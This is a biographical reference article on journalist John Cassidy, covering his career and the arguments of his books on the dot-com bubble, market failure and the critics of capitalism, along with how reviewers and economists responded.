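# John Cassidy: economics journalist, author and New Yorker staff writer

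## Who is John Cassidy, and how did he become an economics journalist?

John Cassidy (born 1963) is a British-American journalist who writes about economics for The New Yorker. He joined the staff in 1995 and now writes its economics and politics column, The Financial Page. He has written three books. *Dot.con* (2002) is about the internet stock boom of the 1990s. *How Markets Fail* (2009), which is about the ideas behind the 2008 financial crisis, was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025) is a history of industrial capitalism told through the people who objected to it. He has also written recently about how artificial intelligence might affect work and wages.

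"I started off as an economic historian," Cassidy said in The UnPopulist's podcast interview *How the Right and the Left Converged Against Capitalism*, adding that his interest in the history of ideas came later. His biographies list no history degree, so he seems to mean a way of doing economics that stays close to data and particular events. He made a similar remark in April 2026 in EconoFact's public question-and-answer session *Capitalism Through the Centuries*, where he called himself "much more of a sort of materialist" than the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that ideas rule the world. Cassidy thinks ideas matter most in a crisis, when politicians look for new ones.

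### Leeds and Oxford

Cassidy grew up in Leeds, an industrial city in the north of England, in a family of Irish immigrants who arrived in the 1940s and 1950s. His father went to work at Kirkstall Forge, a large steel works, but left after seeing a machine take off a co-worker's arms and spent the rest of his working life in construction. Cassidy told this story on Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, in an interview about *Capitalism and Its Critics*, when asked about his family's relationship with capitalism.

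In the same interview, Cassidy said that at 11 or 12 he was learning golf at Gotts Park, a scrappy municipal course in Armley, a rough part of Leeds with a Victorian jail. Some fifty years later, he was researching the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s after Parliament had rejected their petitions for protection. He found that the park's name came from Benjamin Gott, a wool manufacturer and one of the first industrialists, who had a part in the Luddite story. Cassidy's family connection with Leeds goes back only a generation, but he thinks the history "speaks to me in a way that perhaps it wouldn't to somebody else".

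He also grew up under what he calls managed capitalism, the mixed economy of the decades after 1945, which combined private firms with state management of demand and a welfare state. He later wrote about it as history. In EconoFact's *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025), an earlier conversation with host Michael Klein, he described it as the high point of a social bargain between workers and owners. Cassidy was 16 when Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979 and began to dismantle that system.

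Cassidy won a scholarship to Oxford, where he studied economics at University College and graduated in 1984. His course followed the British Keynesian tradition, which the government was abandoning at about that time. He learned a fair part of his economics later, on the job. For example, he now draws heavily on Karl Polanyi, the Vienna-born political economist who argued that attempts to build a pure free market provoke a political reaction. Cassidy told EconoFact that he never studied Polanyi at Oxford and heard of him only much later, through journalism.

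### To America on a fellowship

Cassidy moved to the United States in 1984. He held a Harkness Fellowship, an award for travel and study there that British journalists have used for generations. According to *Harold Evans*, an online biography of the newspaper editor, Evans held one in 1956–57, well before his 14 years editing The Sunday Times. The biography also quotes the American writer Nicholas Lemann on the "long line of British journalists" who did much the same, from Alistair Cooke to Andrew Sullivan.

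It is less clear where Cassidy studied on the fellowship. According to EBSCO's *John Cassidy*, a reference entry, he began graduate work in New York on it, but other biographical accounts place him at Harvard. Both may be right. *Cassidy, John 1963–*, the Encyclopedia.com entry, mentions neither the fellowship nor Harvard, but it dates his Oxford degree to 1984 and his master's from Columbia University to 1986. Columbia's journalism course takes about a year, so he could have spent a year at Harvard first. This is a guess based on the dates, and only a record from the fellowship or Harvard could settle the question.

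Sources also disagree about when Cassidy earned his second master's degree, in economics from New York University. EBSCO puts both master's degrees in the 1980s, while *Cassidy, John 1963–* dates the economics degree to 1998. If the later date, which is more exact, is correct, Cassidy went back to study economics during the stock boom that became the subject of his first book, after he had been a business editor at two newspapers and a New Yorker writer for three years.

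### The Sunday Times and the New York Post

Cassidy joined The Sunday Times of London in 1986, and the biographies differ on his first job there too. According to EBSCO, he joined as Washington bureau chief. That is unlikely, since he was 23 and had just finished journalism school. Encyclopedia.com gives a more believable sequence: financial correspondent in 1986–87, New York correspondent in 1987–88, Washington bureau chief from 1989 to 1991 and business editor from 1991 to 1993. WGBH's *John Cassidy*, a short biography from the Boston broadcaster, lists the last two jobs in the same order. EBSCO most likely combined the year he joined the paper with the best-known post he held in Washington.

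Cassidy told Keen On America that one of his first big stories was the stock-market crash of 1987, which fits the dates of his early jobs. He was then either still the paper's financial correspondent or newly its man in New York. On October 19, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost more than a fifth of its value. The crash introduced him early to a subject he has kept returning to, the speculative bubble, in which asset prices rise far beyond what likely earnings justify, sustained by buyers who expect to sell at a higher price. The 1987 market may not have been a bubble, since American shares regained their old level within about two years. The internet boom, which he reported on a decade later, is a clearer example.

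When Cassidy was a young reporter in Washington, he said in the same interview, "all the conservatives used to wear Adam Smith badges". Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish economist, had become a party symbol of free trade and small government. Cassidy mentioned the badges in 2025 to contrast those conservatives with Donald Trump, who is not seen wearing one. Cassidy had reported from Washington when the free-market consensus was at its most confident, and he was still covering American politics when the Republican Party dropped much of it.

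In 1993 he moved to the New York Post, a tabloid, as business editor, and in 1994 he became its deputy editor. Rupert Murdoch owned The Sunday Times and had just taken back control of the Post, so Cassidy stayed within the same company. It is not known whether Murdoch or his executives arranged the move. By his early thirties Cassidy had run the business pages of newspapers in Britain and the United States. After the Post, he gave up editing to write.

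### The New Yorker

The New Yorker hired Cassidy as a staff writer in 1995, when its editor, Tina Brown, was remaking the magazine. Weintraub (1995), in *Tina Brown's New Yorker*, called it timelier, hipper and more colourful than before, and asked whether it had lost what made it distinctive. According to CT Forum's *Tina Brown*, a speaker's biography, Brown hired 75 new writers and editors before she left in 1998, presumably including Cassidy. A newspaperman who could explain the economy on a deadline would have suited an editor who wanted the magazine to be more topical, but neither he nor Brown seems to have said publicly who approached whom, or why.

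His early subjects there included the squeeze on middle-class incomes, in 1995, and Karl Marx, in 1997. The second essay presented Marx as a student of capitalism whose account of its global spread had outlasted the communist states that claimed him. It was an unusual essay to publish during a boom, especially for a writer who had recently been deputy editor of the New York Post.

Many of the long articles that followed are profiles. "I am a New Yorker writer," Cassidy told Keen On America, adding that the easiest way to make a subject readable is to build it around people. In April 2000, about six weeks after the Nasdaq index of technology shares peaked, he profiled Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The profile's title, "The Fountainhead", is also that of a novel by Ayn Rand, the free-market writer whose circle Greenspan had belonged to as a young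 man. Two years later, in *Dot.con*, Cassidy put Greenspan among those who had helped to inflate the bubble. He profiled Mark Zuckerberg in May 2006, as Facebook was opening up from a site for college students into a public network, and the hedge-fund manager Ray Dalio in July 2011. Both profiles are listed in *John Cassidy*, a page on Longform, an archive of magazine journalism. He has also written about subjects well outside finance. His December 2003 article on David Kelly, the British weapons expert who died after officials exposed him as a source for reports on the case for war in Iraq, was a finalist for a National Magazine Award.

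His bluntest piece is "What Good Is Wall Street?", published in November 2010, two years after the American government rescued the banks. WNYC's *John Cassidy appears in the following*, a list of his radio interviews, summarizes it as arguing that the work investment bankers do today is socially worthless. Longform quotes its line about an industry that "doesn't design, build, or sell a single tangible thing". That line alone proves little, because tax lawyers and piano teachers make nothing tangible either. Cassidy made a better argument for EconoFact in 2026, about who bears the losses when a business fails. A company that makes bad golf clubs loses its customers to a rival and goes out of business. The financial firms behind the boom in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) earned very large profits during the boom. When the loans went bad, taxpayers rescued the banks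 directly, and the Federal Reserve propped up private lenders for years with its own credit. If somebody else absorbs the losses, high profits are poor evidence that finance is useful, which explains why Cassidy does not accept them as proof. This argument does not show that all investment banking is worthless, which was his claim in 2010.

In "The Demand Doctor", published in the issue of October 10, 2011, Cassidy asked whether Keynes's remedy could still revive the American economy. Unemployment was close to nine per cent, and conservative economists were insisting that the remedy had been tried and had failed. Cassidy told EconoFact that he is "a big defender of Keynesianism", though he grants that the system it produced created its own problems in the 1970s, when inflation rose and profits fell. He sees Keynes as a late Victorian liberal rather than a man of the left. He told Keen On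 America that Keynes wanted to preserve as much of the market economy as he could but saw one fatal flaw in it: recessions can feed on themselves until the whole system gives way.

In March 2014 he reviewed *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, by the French economist Thomas Piketty, in "Forces of Divergence", which discusses whether surging inequality is built into capitalism. Piketty argues that it tends to be, because when the return on wealth exceeds economic growth, those who already own a great deal pull further ahead. Looking back in 2025, Cassidy said Piketty's main contribution was measuring inequality. People had a vague idea that it was rising, but Piketty and his colleagues calculated the shares of income and wealth going to the top 10 per cent, the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent, and showed that they rose steeply from the 1970s to about 2010. Cassidy told Keen On America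 that the right could not dismiss the figures, since they came from economists with orthodox training. That is a little overstated, because economists who adjust the American tax data differently find a much smaller rise at the top, and the dispute continues.

Cassidy has also written for other publications, including The New York Review of Books. In 2014 and early 2015 he wrote a run of articles for the business magazine Fortune, several of them on the Federal Reserve. One title listed on *John Cassidy*, Fortune's page of his work, calls the Fed's policy of very cheap money "risky, unfair, and essential". This view is fairly typical of him, in that he defends government intervention but concedes a good deal to the other side.

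### The blog and The Financial Page

In September 2009 Cassidy began a blog on The New Yorker's website called Rational Irrationality, his term for conduct that is sensible for each person or firm but harmful when everyone does it. The idea is central to *How Markets Fail*, which came out the same autumn. EBSCO describes the blog as biweekly, while an undated EconoFact biography credits him with a daily column on politics and economics, so he evidently began writing more often at some point.

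The shorter form led him to cover more politics. WNYC's *John Cassidy*, the New York radio station's list of his later appearances, includes segments on the result of the 2012 election, Edward Snowden, the new leader of the British Labour Party and, in September 2016, why scandals did not seem to hurt Donald Trump. It also includes segments on jobs reports and interest rates, but these no longer dominate. Some readers used his articles to teach themselves. Berny Belvedere, who interviewed him for The UnPopulist, recalled saving up his articles when iPads were new and looking up every term he wanted to understand better.

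James Surowiecki had written The New Yorker's Financial Page for 17 years when he left the magazine in March 2017 (Roush, 2017, *Surowiecki leaves The New Yorker*). Cassidy was writing it by the spring of 2025 and still was in October 2026, when he gave a talk at Bard College (Levy Economics Institute, *Capitalism and Its Critics*). He took over the column sometime between 2017 and 2025, and may not have been Surowiecki's immediate successor.

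## What did his first two books say about bubbles and market failure?

*Dot.con* and *How Markets Fail* are both about how a market full of clever, well-informed people can end in disaster. The first tells the story of one bubble. In the second, published seven years later, Cassidy looks for an economic theory to explain such episodes and applies it to a much larger crash.

### How the internet bubble formed

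*Dot.con* came out in early 2002, while internet shares were still falling. Much of its explanation for the bubble concerns household savings. About a quarter of American households owned shares in 1983, and almost half did by 1998, directly or through mutual funds, which pool many small investors' money. Cassidy thinks this mattered as much as any new technology, according to Salon's mostly favourable review, *California scheming* (2002). Rising prices drew savings into the funds, the funds bought more shares, and prices rose again.

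The boom in internet shares began with Netscape, which made an early web browser and sold shares to the public on August 9, 1995. Its bankers first considered a price of $14 a share, then doubled it to $28. The 1995 Blog (2014) records that the shares opened at $71 and closed at $58.25. Netscape had little or no profit, so Wall Street learned from the sale that a company could go public without any.

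That was very good for venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies and make their money when they sell. They had usually needed to wait until a company was earning something, but now they could sell to the public much sooner. The buyers then took on the risk that the company would never make money.

The buyers relied on Wall Street analysts, who had a conflict of interest. Mary Meeker of Morgan Stanley advised investors on internet shares while the bank earned fees for bringing internet companies to market. Her *Internet Report* of February 1996 helped persuade other financiers that there was more money to be made. Cassidy writes that financial success corrupts "people's judgment rather than their probity", and he does not accuse her of simple dishonesty. Journalists wanted a person to focus the story on. Many described how Jeff Bezos had started Amazon in a garage, but few mentioned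 that he had rented a house with a garage so that he could later tell that story.

Small investors came in through online brokers, and many of them followed the "greater fool" theory, which holds that a share is worth buying at any price if someone else will pay more. Cassidy's main example is Priceline, which sold airline tickets on the web. O'Malley, in *The Books*, reprints his account of its flotation in March 1999. In 1998 the company had paid $36.5 million for tickets that it sold for about $35 million. With its other costs, including nearly $60 million in stock options given to airlines, it lost more than $114 million. By the end of its first day of trading it was worth almost $10 billion, more than United, Continental and Northwest Airlines combined. Cassidy argues that few people would have bought such a share on their own judgment. He thinks they bought because they had seen others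 do so and get rich, and that this is when a rising market becomes a bubble.

Cassidy thinks that people inside such a market will not stop it, so outsiders have to. This is his case against Alan Greenspan, to whom he gives two chapters. Greenspan had wondered aloud about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, but he did little about it and later spoke often of the benefits of new technology. In the autumn of 1998 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times to calm the markets after Russia defaulted on its debts. The Nasdaq then more than tripled in about a year and a half. Cassidy's criticism is fair, but the Fed had a difficult choice because it sets one interest rate for the whole economy. A rate high enough to stop people buying Priceline shares would also have hurt house builders and car makers at a time when inflation was low.

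The Fed did start raising rates in June 1999. Cassidy lists its increases in early 2000 among the signs that the end was near, along with founders selling their own shares and a 60-year high in borrowing from brokers to buy stock. The Nasdaq closed at its peak of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, according to the reference article *Dot-com bubble*. By October 9, 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent to 1,114, according to *The Beginning of the "Dot-Com Bubble"*. The introduction to a later academic book, *Bubbles and Crashes*, puts the loss at $4.4 trillion. It also describes an index of 400 internet shares that rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 per cent in nine months. Anyone who had bought that index at the start and held on would still have doubled their money. The losers were those who bought late, as the greater-fool theory would predict.

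### Was it a con?

The book had some very good reviews. Open Road Media's *Dot.Con* quotes the Wall Street Journal calling it "a marvelous book". Its critics mostly objected to the title. In Washington Monthly's *Net Loss*, Nicholas Thompson complained that Cassidy blamed an "unscrupulous alliance" of insiders without showing that any of them had set out to dupe the public. Thompson wrote that everybody knew analysts like Meeker had conflicts of interest, and that many investors knew they were buying bad companies and hoped to sell in time. A former analyst at the bank Bear Stearns made a similar point to Frontline, the American documentary series, saying that the public had clamoured for internet shares. He also said he "didn't give much thought" to why he had never advised anyone to sell, which gives Cassidy's argument some support.

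Thompson also found careless errors. The book says that the Altair, a 1975 computer, was named after a character in *Star Wars*, which came out in 1977. It calls the co-founder of Microsoft Paul Allaire instead of Paul Allen. Allaire was a former chairman of Xerox who sat on Priceline's board. In the Priceline passage, Cassidy says that a share issued at $16 and closing at $68 had risen 425 per cent, when it had risen 325 per cent.

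Charles Mann made a more serious argument in his review of *Dot.Con* for The American Prospect. He used the book's own data on 244 internet companies that had gone public at least two years before August 2001, of which only 77, about a third, had ceased to exist as independent companies. Of 194 companies founded during the South Sea bubble of 1720, with which Cassidy compares the internet boom, four survived. Mann added that the Dow had more than doubled between January 1995 and January 2002, and that the recession after the crash was shallow. However, survival is a weak test, since a company can survive while its shareholders lose nearly everything, and the Dow contained few internet companies. Mann also wrote too early, as the Nasdaq fell by more than another 40 per cent before October.

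But Mann and Thompson were right that Cassidy underrated the internet. He joked about "Amazon's Law", which held that the more money the company took in, the more it lost. Amazon reported its first quarterly profit just as the book reached the shops, and is now one of the most valuable companies in the world. Cassidy was right about Priceline's share price, which had fallen about 99 per cent from its peak by the end of 2000. But the company grew into Booking Holdings, one of the world's largest travel businesses, while United Airlines, despite its planes and landing slots, filed for bankruptcy in December 2002.

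*Dot.con* also leaves it unclear whether the bubble was irrational. Cassidy borrows the phrase "the madness of crowds" from the Victorian writer Charles Mackay, and Mann quotes Cassidy blaming the "greed and gullibility" of the public. But according to the British publisher's description, reproduced by World of Books, nothing about the bubble was irrational, because fund managers, analysts and journalists were all acting in their own interest. It is hard to see how both can be the main explanation, and *How Markets Fail* gives a better answer.

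### Utopian economics and its conditions

*How Markets Fail* came out in November 2009 and has three parts. The first is a history of what Cassidy calls "utopian economics". It begins with Adam Smith, moves on to Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who saw prices as a way to pass on information that no planner could collect, and ends with the mathematicians who turned Smith's "invisible hand" into a theorem.

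In the theorem, an economy is "efficient" if no possible change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. A competitive market will reach this state if no firm has monopoly power, all buyers and sellers have the same information and act on it rationally, and nobody imposes costs on others without paying for them. Cassidy accepts the theorem but objects to people who forget these conditions and use it to argue against regulation in general.

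Robert Solow, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, thought Cassidy explained this well. In *Hedging America*, published in The New Republic, Solow added a point about taxes. Suppose a plumber would do an hour's work for $50 and a customer would pay exactly that. A 20 per cent tax leaves her only $40, so she turns the job down and both of them lose something, which makes the tax inefficient. But if the revenue pays for the education of poor children, abolishing the tax would make those children worse off, and the theorem gives no grounds for calling that an improvement.

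### Four ways for a market to fail

The second part, "reality-based economics", is about what happens when the conditions do not hold. Cassidy begins with spillovers, the costs that one person's activity imposes on others. A chemical plant that pays nothing for polluting the air will make more chemicals than it would if it had to pay. Banks have spillovers too. A bank that fails may bring down other banks that lent to it, along with businesses that needed credit and had no say in the risks it took.

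Hidden information can ruin a market in a different way, as the American economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 using second-hand cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale falls, buyers lower their offers, and more of the better cars leave the market. Eventually there may be hardly any trade, even though many people would buy a good car at a fair price.

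Herding is a particular problem among professional investors. Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest, so nobody has a reason to give an honest opinion. A fund manager who sells too early in a boom may lose clients long before prices fall. Clients are more forgiving of a manager who stays in and loses money along with everyone else.

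Cassidy explains credit booms using the work of Hyman Minsky, an American economist who died in 1996 with little following in his profession. Minsky sorted borrowers by how they expect to pay their debts. Hedge borrowers, the safest, can pay both the interest and the original loan out of their income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but must keep renewing the loan. Ponzi borrowers cannot even pay the interest, and depend on the assets they bought rising in price. In good times few borrowers default, so lenders relax their standards and more of the lending goes to the two riskier groups. A long calm therefore makes the system more fragile. When prices stop rising, the Ponzi borrowers have to sell, and their sales push down the value of other borrowers' assets.

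### Rational irrationality

Many of these failures are cases of rational irrationality, the idea that gave Cassidy's blog its name. He takes its logic from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The numbers in the following example are this reference's own. Two banks must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to make risky loans.

| | Bank B holds back | Bank B lends |
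|---|---|---|
| **Bank A holds back** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 8 |
| **Bank A lends** | A earns 8, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If Bank B holds back, Bank A earns 5 by holding back too, but 8 by lending. If Bank B lends, Bank A earns nothing by holding back, but 2 by lending. So Bank A does better to lend whatever Bank B does, and the same is true of Bank B. Both lend and earn 2 each, though each would have earned 5 if both had held back.

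Better information would not help, since both banks can read the table, and a promise would not help, since each would gain 3 by breaking it. A regulator could solve the problem by charging 4 for risky lending. Lending alone would then earn 4, which is less than 5, and lending alongside the other bank would lose 2. Both banks would hold back and be better off. The example is too gloomy in one respect, because real banks deal with each other for years and can learn to be careful. But there are many more than two real banks, and their managers may collect bonuses long before the loans go bad.

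Cassidy applies the idea to Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, who said in July 2007, four months before he lost the job, that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Cassidy thinks Prince was describing his position accurately, though people have often quoted the remark as proof of stupidity. If Citigroup had stopped lending while its rivals were making large profits, its shareholders might well have replaced him.

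### The crisis of 2007–09

The third part of the book uses these ideas to explain the crisis. The Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate from 6.5 per cent to 1 per cent between 2001 and 2003, and house prices rose quickly. Brokers earned a fee for each mortgage they arranged, whether or not the borrower could pay. Lenders sold the mortgages to banks, which bundled them into bonds. The banks also paid the rating agencies, which gave most of the bonds high grades. The investors who bought the bonds knew very little about the borrowers. Many subprime borrowers were in Minsky's Ponzi group, since they could keep up their payments only if their house rose in value and they took out a new loan against it.

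House prices stopped rising in 2006. By the summer of 2007, banks knew that some of them had heavy losses, but not which ones, so they became unwilling to lend to any, much like Akerlof's car buyers. Each then tried to protect itself by selling assets, which lowered prices and forced others to sell. Cassidy compares this to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when it opened in June 2000. The people on it adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

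Cassidy blames government as well as private firms. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in December 2009, he said greed, short-sightedness and government failure contributed to the crisis, but he did not think they were enough to explain it. The Kirkus review of *How Markets Fail* quotes him describing cheap money combined with deregulation as "a form of crony capitalism".

Kirkus gave the book a starred review and called it elegant and readable. Ivan Fallon, in The Independent, thought Cassidy wrote more like an economic historian than a journalist. The book was a finalist for the 2010 Pulitzer Prize in general nonfiction, which went to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*. Meskill (2026) wrote in *John Cassidy, How Markets Fail* of plans to assign parts of the book in a course on capitalism since 1945.

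Solow admired the book but had reservations. He thought Cassidy was too ready to present the debate as a battle of light against darkness, and he called the label "reality-based" tendentious, since markets often work and the theory of how they work is about reality too. He also wished Cassidy had asked why free-market enthusiasts had won so much more attention than their critics, and whether modern finance is useful even when it does not break down. Cassidy took up the last question that November in "What Good Is Wall Street?".

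Robert Pollin, a left-wing economist, praised the book in Monthly Review for giving Minsky due credit, but complained that it never seriously considered how to turn its ideas into policies and institutions. This is a weakness, because a regulator has to guess the profits to set the right penalty, which is harder than reading them from a table, and the banks have every reason to mislead it.

### The Chicago economists reply

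In January 2010 Cassidy published "After the Blowup", an article about how economists at the University of Chicago, the home of free-market economics, had responded to the crisis. He also posted the full interviews on his blog. John Cochrane, one of the economists, wrote in *New Yorker interview*, a note on his website, that the article was unflattering but Cassidy had been decent enough to post the interviews, which sounded "a lot more sensible".

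The most important interview was with Eugene Fama, who is known for the efficient-markets hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, as Clement (2007) summarises it in *Interview with Eugene Fama*, investors compete so hard that share prices quickly reflect what anyone knows, which makes them good estimates of what companies are worth. Fama told Cassidy that the theory had held up well in the crisis, since share prices had started to fall before people recognised the recession, as they should in an efficient market. He also said, "I don't even know what a bubble means." When Cassidy suggested a long period in which prices depart from economic fundamentals, Fama replied that anyone who could identify such a period at the time could make a fortune by betting on its end. He added that somebody always says prices are too high, and people remember the ones who turn out to be right.

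This is a strong objection, and the history of the dot-com boom partly supports it. Barton Biggs of Morgan Stanley, whom Cassidy quotes with approval in *Dot.con*, compared the market to that of 1929 as early as 1996. Mann pointed out that an investor who sold on Biggs's advice would have done much worse than one who stayed in until 2002. Defining "bubble" differently does not fully answer the objection either. In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner borrow the historian Charles Kindleberger's definition of a bubble as a long rise in prices that then implodes. This definition is clear enough, but nobody can apply it until prices have imploded.

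Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist at Chicago, gave Cassidy a better reply, which Greenbackd (2010) reprints. Thaler said that Fama's theory makes two claims. The first is that there is no free lunch, meaning that investors cannot beat the market without taking more risk, and the second is that the price is right. The crisis had not damaged the first claim, but Thaler thought two enormous bubbles in a decade had put the second in serious doubt.

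The sale of Palm shares in March 2000 is good evidence for this distinction. The technology company 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm, its subsidiary, to the public. The market soon valued Palm at more than the whole of 3Com, although 3Com still owned the rest of Palm. At least one of those prices had to be wrong, and anyone could see this without predicting the future. Yet investors could not easily profit from the mistake, because few Palm shares were available to borrow and sell. A price can therefore be plainly wrong without making it easy for anyone to get rich, so Fama's test does not rule out bubbles.

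Fama's account of the crisis itself is less convincing. He told Cassidy that the recession had caused the trouble in the credit markets, rather than the other way round. But subprime lenders were failing by early 2007, when unemployment was below 5 per cent, and the recession did not begin until that December. When asked what had caused the recession, Fama said that economists do not know what causes recessions. He also blamed government policy for risky mortgages, saying that Washington had pushed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy them. Cassidy answered that the two companies had bought perhaps 20 or 30 per cent of subprime mortgages.

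Other defenders of free markets conceded more. According to dailyeconomicz (2010), Gary Becker, another Nobel laureate at Chicago, told Cassidy that markets "sometimes don't do a very good job" and that finance had just shown this, though he still believed they generally do. Robert Murphy, a free-market economist of the Austrian school, rejected Fama's defence altogether in Consulting by RPM's *Bursting Eugene Fama's Bubble* (2010). Austrians believe bubbles exist and blame central banks for them, so on cheap money they are closer to Cassidy than to Fama.

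Even Fama and Cassidy held fairly similar views on what to do about the banks. In a talk reported in CFA Institute's *Eugene Fama Defends Investor Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2012), Fama said the worst result of the crisis was the belief that some banks are too big to fail. Lenders treat these banks' debts as riskless, so the banks can borrow cheaply and grow even larger. He wished more of them had failed in 2008, but he also wanted regulators to make banks hold much more capital.

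## Why did he write a history of capitalism through its critics?

*Capitalism and Its Critics* came out in May 2025, more than fifteen years after *How Markets Fail*. Cassidy got the idea during the 2016 presidential campaign, when Senator Bernie Sanders was attacking American capitalism from the left and Donald Trump was attacking it from the right. Trump denounced companies that moved jobs abroad and bankers the government had rescued. Cassidy told EconoFact that in all his years of covering American politics he had never seen successful critics on both sides at once. He saw this as a crisis of legitimacy for capitalism.

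He first planned a fairly short book about the years since the Soviet Union collapsed, but dozens of those already existed, and the complaints he wanted to explain turned out to be much older. He told Lynn Parramore in *What's Next for Capitalism*, an interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, that he thought of starting in the 1940s, but then he had to explain the Great Depression, which meant going back further still. At one stage he meant to begin with Friedrich Engels in Manchester. He told James Surowiecki, the former Financial Page columnist, in The Yale Review that his editors asked what that debate was built on. He settled on about 1770, when the first mechanised cotton mill opened in Derbyshire, though he admits the date is a bit arbitrary.

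### What counts as capitalism, and who counts as a critic

Cassidy's working definition of capitalism, given to Keen On America, is production for profit, in markets, by privately owned companies. He wants it to cover many varieties, but it doesn't quite fit one he lists, Chinese state capitalism, because the state owns China's biggest banks and oil companies. In the book he uses a looser definition from the German historian Jürgen Kocka, which involves mobilising capital and producing for profit where property rights are secure. In *A Partial Explanation*, a review for the conservative Claremont Review of Books, Coclanis (2025) objects that this would fit the ancient Phoenicians, and that it leaves out competition and the use of prices to allocate resources. Cassidy avoids the first objection by limiting himself to industrial capitalism, but the second still holds.

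Cassidy's model for telling the story through people was *The Worldly Philosophers*, Robert Heilbroner's popular history of the great economists. When Cassidy first came to New York, he had lunch with Heilbroner. Cassidy wanted more obscure figures than Heilbroner had used, and more from outside the English-speaking world. Most of the 28 chapters give a short life of one critic and then explain the critic's case against capitalism.

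The first chapter is about William Bolts, a Dutchman who worked for the East India Company in Bengal. Elizabeth I had given the company a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600, and by Bolts's time it had shareholders, a board in London and a private army. As the only importer of Indian goods, it could charge high prices in Britain. In India it was a monopsony, a buyer whose suppliers have nobody else to sell to, so it could pay them very little. It also let its employees trade for themselves, and some made fortunes. Bolts traded this way until the company cracked down and dismissed him, and in 1772 he published a book about its abuses. The company ran out of money that year, and the government bailed it out. Many politicians owned its shares. Cassidy compares the bailout with the bank rescues of 2008.

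Coclanis sees Bolts as a disgruntled former employee with a vendetta, rather than a critic of capitalism. The economist Brad DeLong, in *From William Bolts to Jeff Bezos* (2025), thinks Bolts is a brilliant starting point because he saw the danger of combining monopoly, military force and private profit. Cassidy admits that Bolts was serving himself, which does not make his accusations false. But a person can oppose a royal monopoly and still support markets. Adam Smith, the subject of the second chapter, attacked the same company because he wanted competition.

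Cassidy chose critics because, he says, the greatest economists have usually criticised the capitalism of their own time, whatever they thought of the system in general. He therefore includes Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, two of the best-known defenders of free markets. From the 1930s to the 1970s they were leading critics of managed capitalism, and wanted to go back to something closer to its nineteenth-century form. Coclanis replies that they objected only to the government's part in it. That seems right, and it causes a problem for Cassidy. In his introduction, which Porchlight Books published as *An Excerpt from Capitalism and Its Critics*, he writes that the main charge against capitalism, that it is "soulless, exploitative, inequitable, unstable, and destructive", has hardly changed. Friedman and Hayek belong in a history of how capitalism changed, but they believed almost the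 opposite of that charge.

Silvia Federici, an Italian-born Marxist, founded the New York branch of the Wages for Housework campaign in the 1970s. Most of the critics in Cassidy's book wrote about factories, offices or trade, but Federici wrote about the home. A factory needs workers who have eaten and have clean clothes, and in twenty years it will need their children. Women do most of this cooking, washing and child-rearing, usually for no pay. Federici thought that mainstream feminists, who wanted women to get ahead in paid jobs, ignored this exploitation. An employer might reply that a wage large enough to support a family already pays for housework, though the money goes to the husband. Even so, the chapter adds a point that Cassidy's definition of capitalism misses, which is that production for profit depends on housework that isn't itself done for profit.

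### Four recurring complaints

In 2026 Cassidy told EconoFact that four complaints about capitalism had recurred since the Industrial Revolution. The oldest is that it distributes its rewards unfairly. In the 1820s William Thompson, a landowner from Cork, argued that this was also inefficient, because an extra pound does more for a poor labourer than for a rich landlord, so moving it from landlord to labourer raises total happiness. The usual objection is that people may produce less if they expect to lose what they earn, which would leave less to share out.

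A second complaint is that capitalism is unstable unless governments intervene. When a financial crisis spread from New York to Europe in 1857, Marx and Engels hoped it would be the last one. Mason notes in *Can we replace capitalism?* that Marx called the crash "BEAUTIFUL". Capitalism recovered, as it has from every crisis since. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, whom Stalin's government shot in 1938, thought that capitalism moved in long waves driven by new technology and investment, and doubted that it was bound to collapse.

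Complaints that capitalism damages nature also predate worries about the climate. American transcendentalist writers were making them in the 1840s. Economists now treat pollution as a spillover, as Cassidy did in *How Markets Fail*. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, whom he presents as the founder of the "degrowth" movement, went further and questioned economic growth itself.

Cassidy says the fourth complaint, about monopoly, was not prominent in the early years of industrial capitalism. Bolts and Smith had complained about monopolies in the 1770s, but the Crown had granted those. Later monopolies grew out of competition, as big companies took over whole industries from the 1860s on. Digital markets make this easier because serving one more customer costs almost nothing and the largest firm has the greatest advantage.

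In *Enemies of the Market Mindset*, a review for The Wall Street Journal, Stuttaford (2025) says he thinks the critics' consistency shows how dogmatic many of them are, because they kept making the same charges while capitalism and technology were transforming living standards. Coclanis estimates that people in rich countries are about 25 times better off than in 1800, and people in developing countries about eleven times. Cassidy accepts that growth has been enormous. He told EconoFact that British wages lagged behind productivity for the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution but later caught up, which is why he thinks Marx's predictions of revolution failed in western Europe. Stuttaford's point about living standards is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks capitalism must make workers poorer, but a weaker reply to complaints about crises or pollution, since rich countries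 have plenty of both.

### From managed capitalism to hypercapitalism

Cassidy thinks capitalism has lasted because it keeps changing. The free-market version of the nineteenth century gave way to decades of war and depression and, after 1945, to managed capitalism. Governments restrained finance and kept unemployment low, which gave workers bargaining power. Business, labour and government all gained from this arrangement. Cassidy told Surowiecki that it would not have happened without the Depression and the Second World War. After the British working class had been fighting for six years, nobody could argue that it did not deserve health care.

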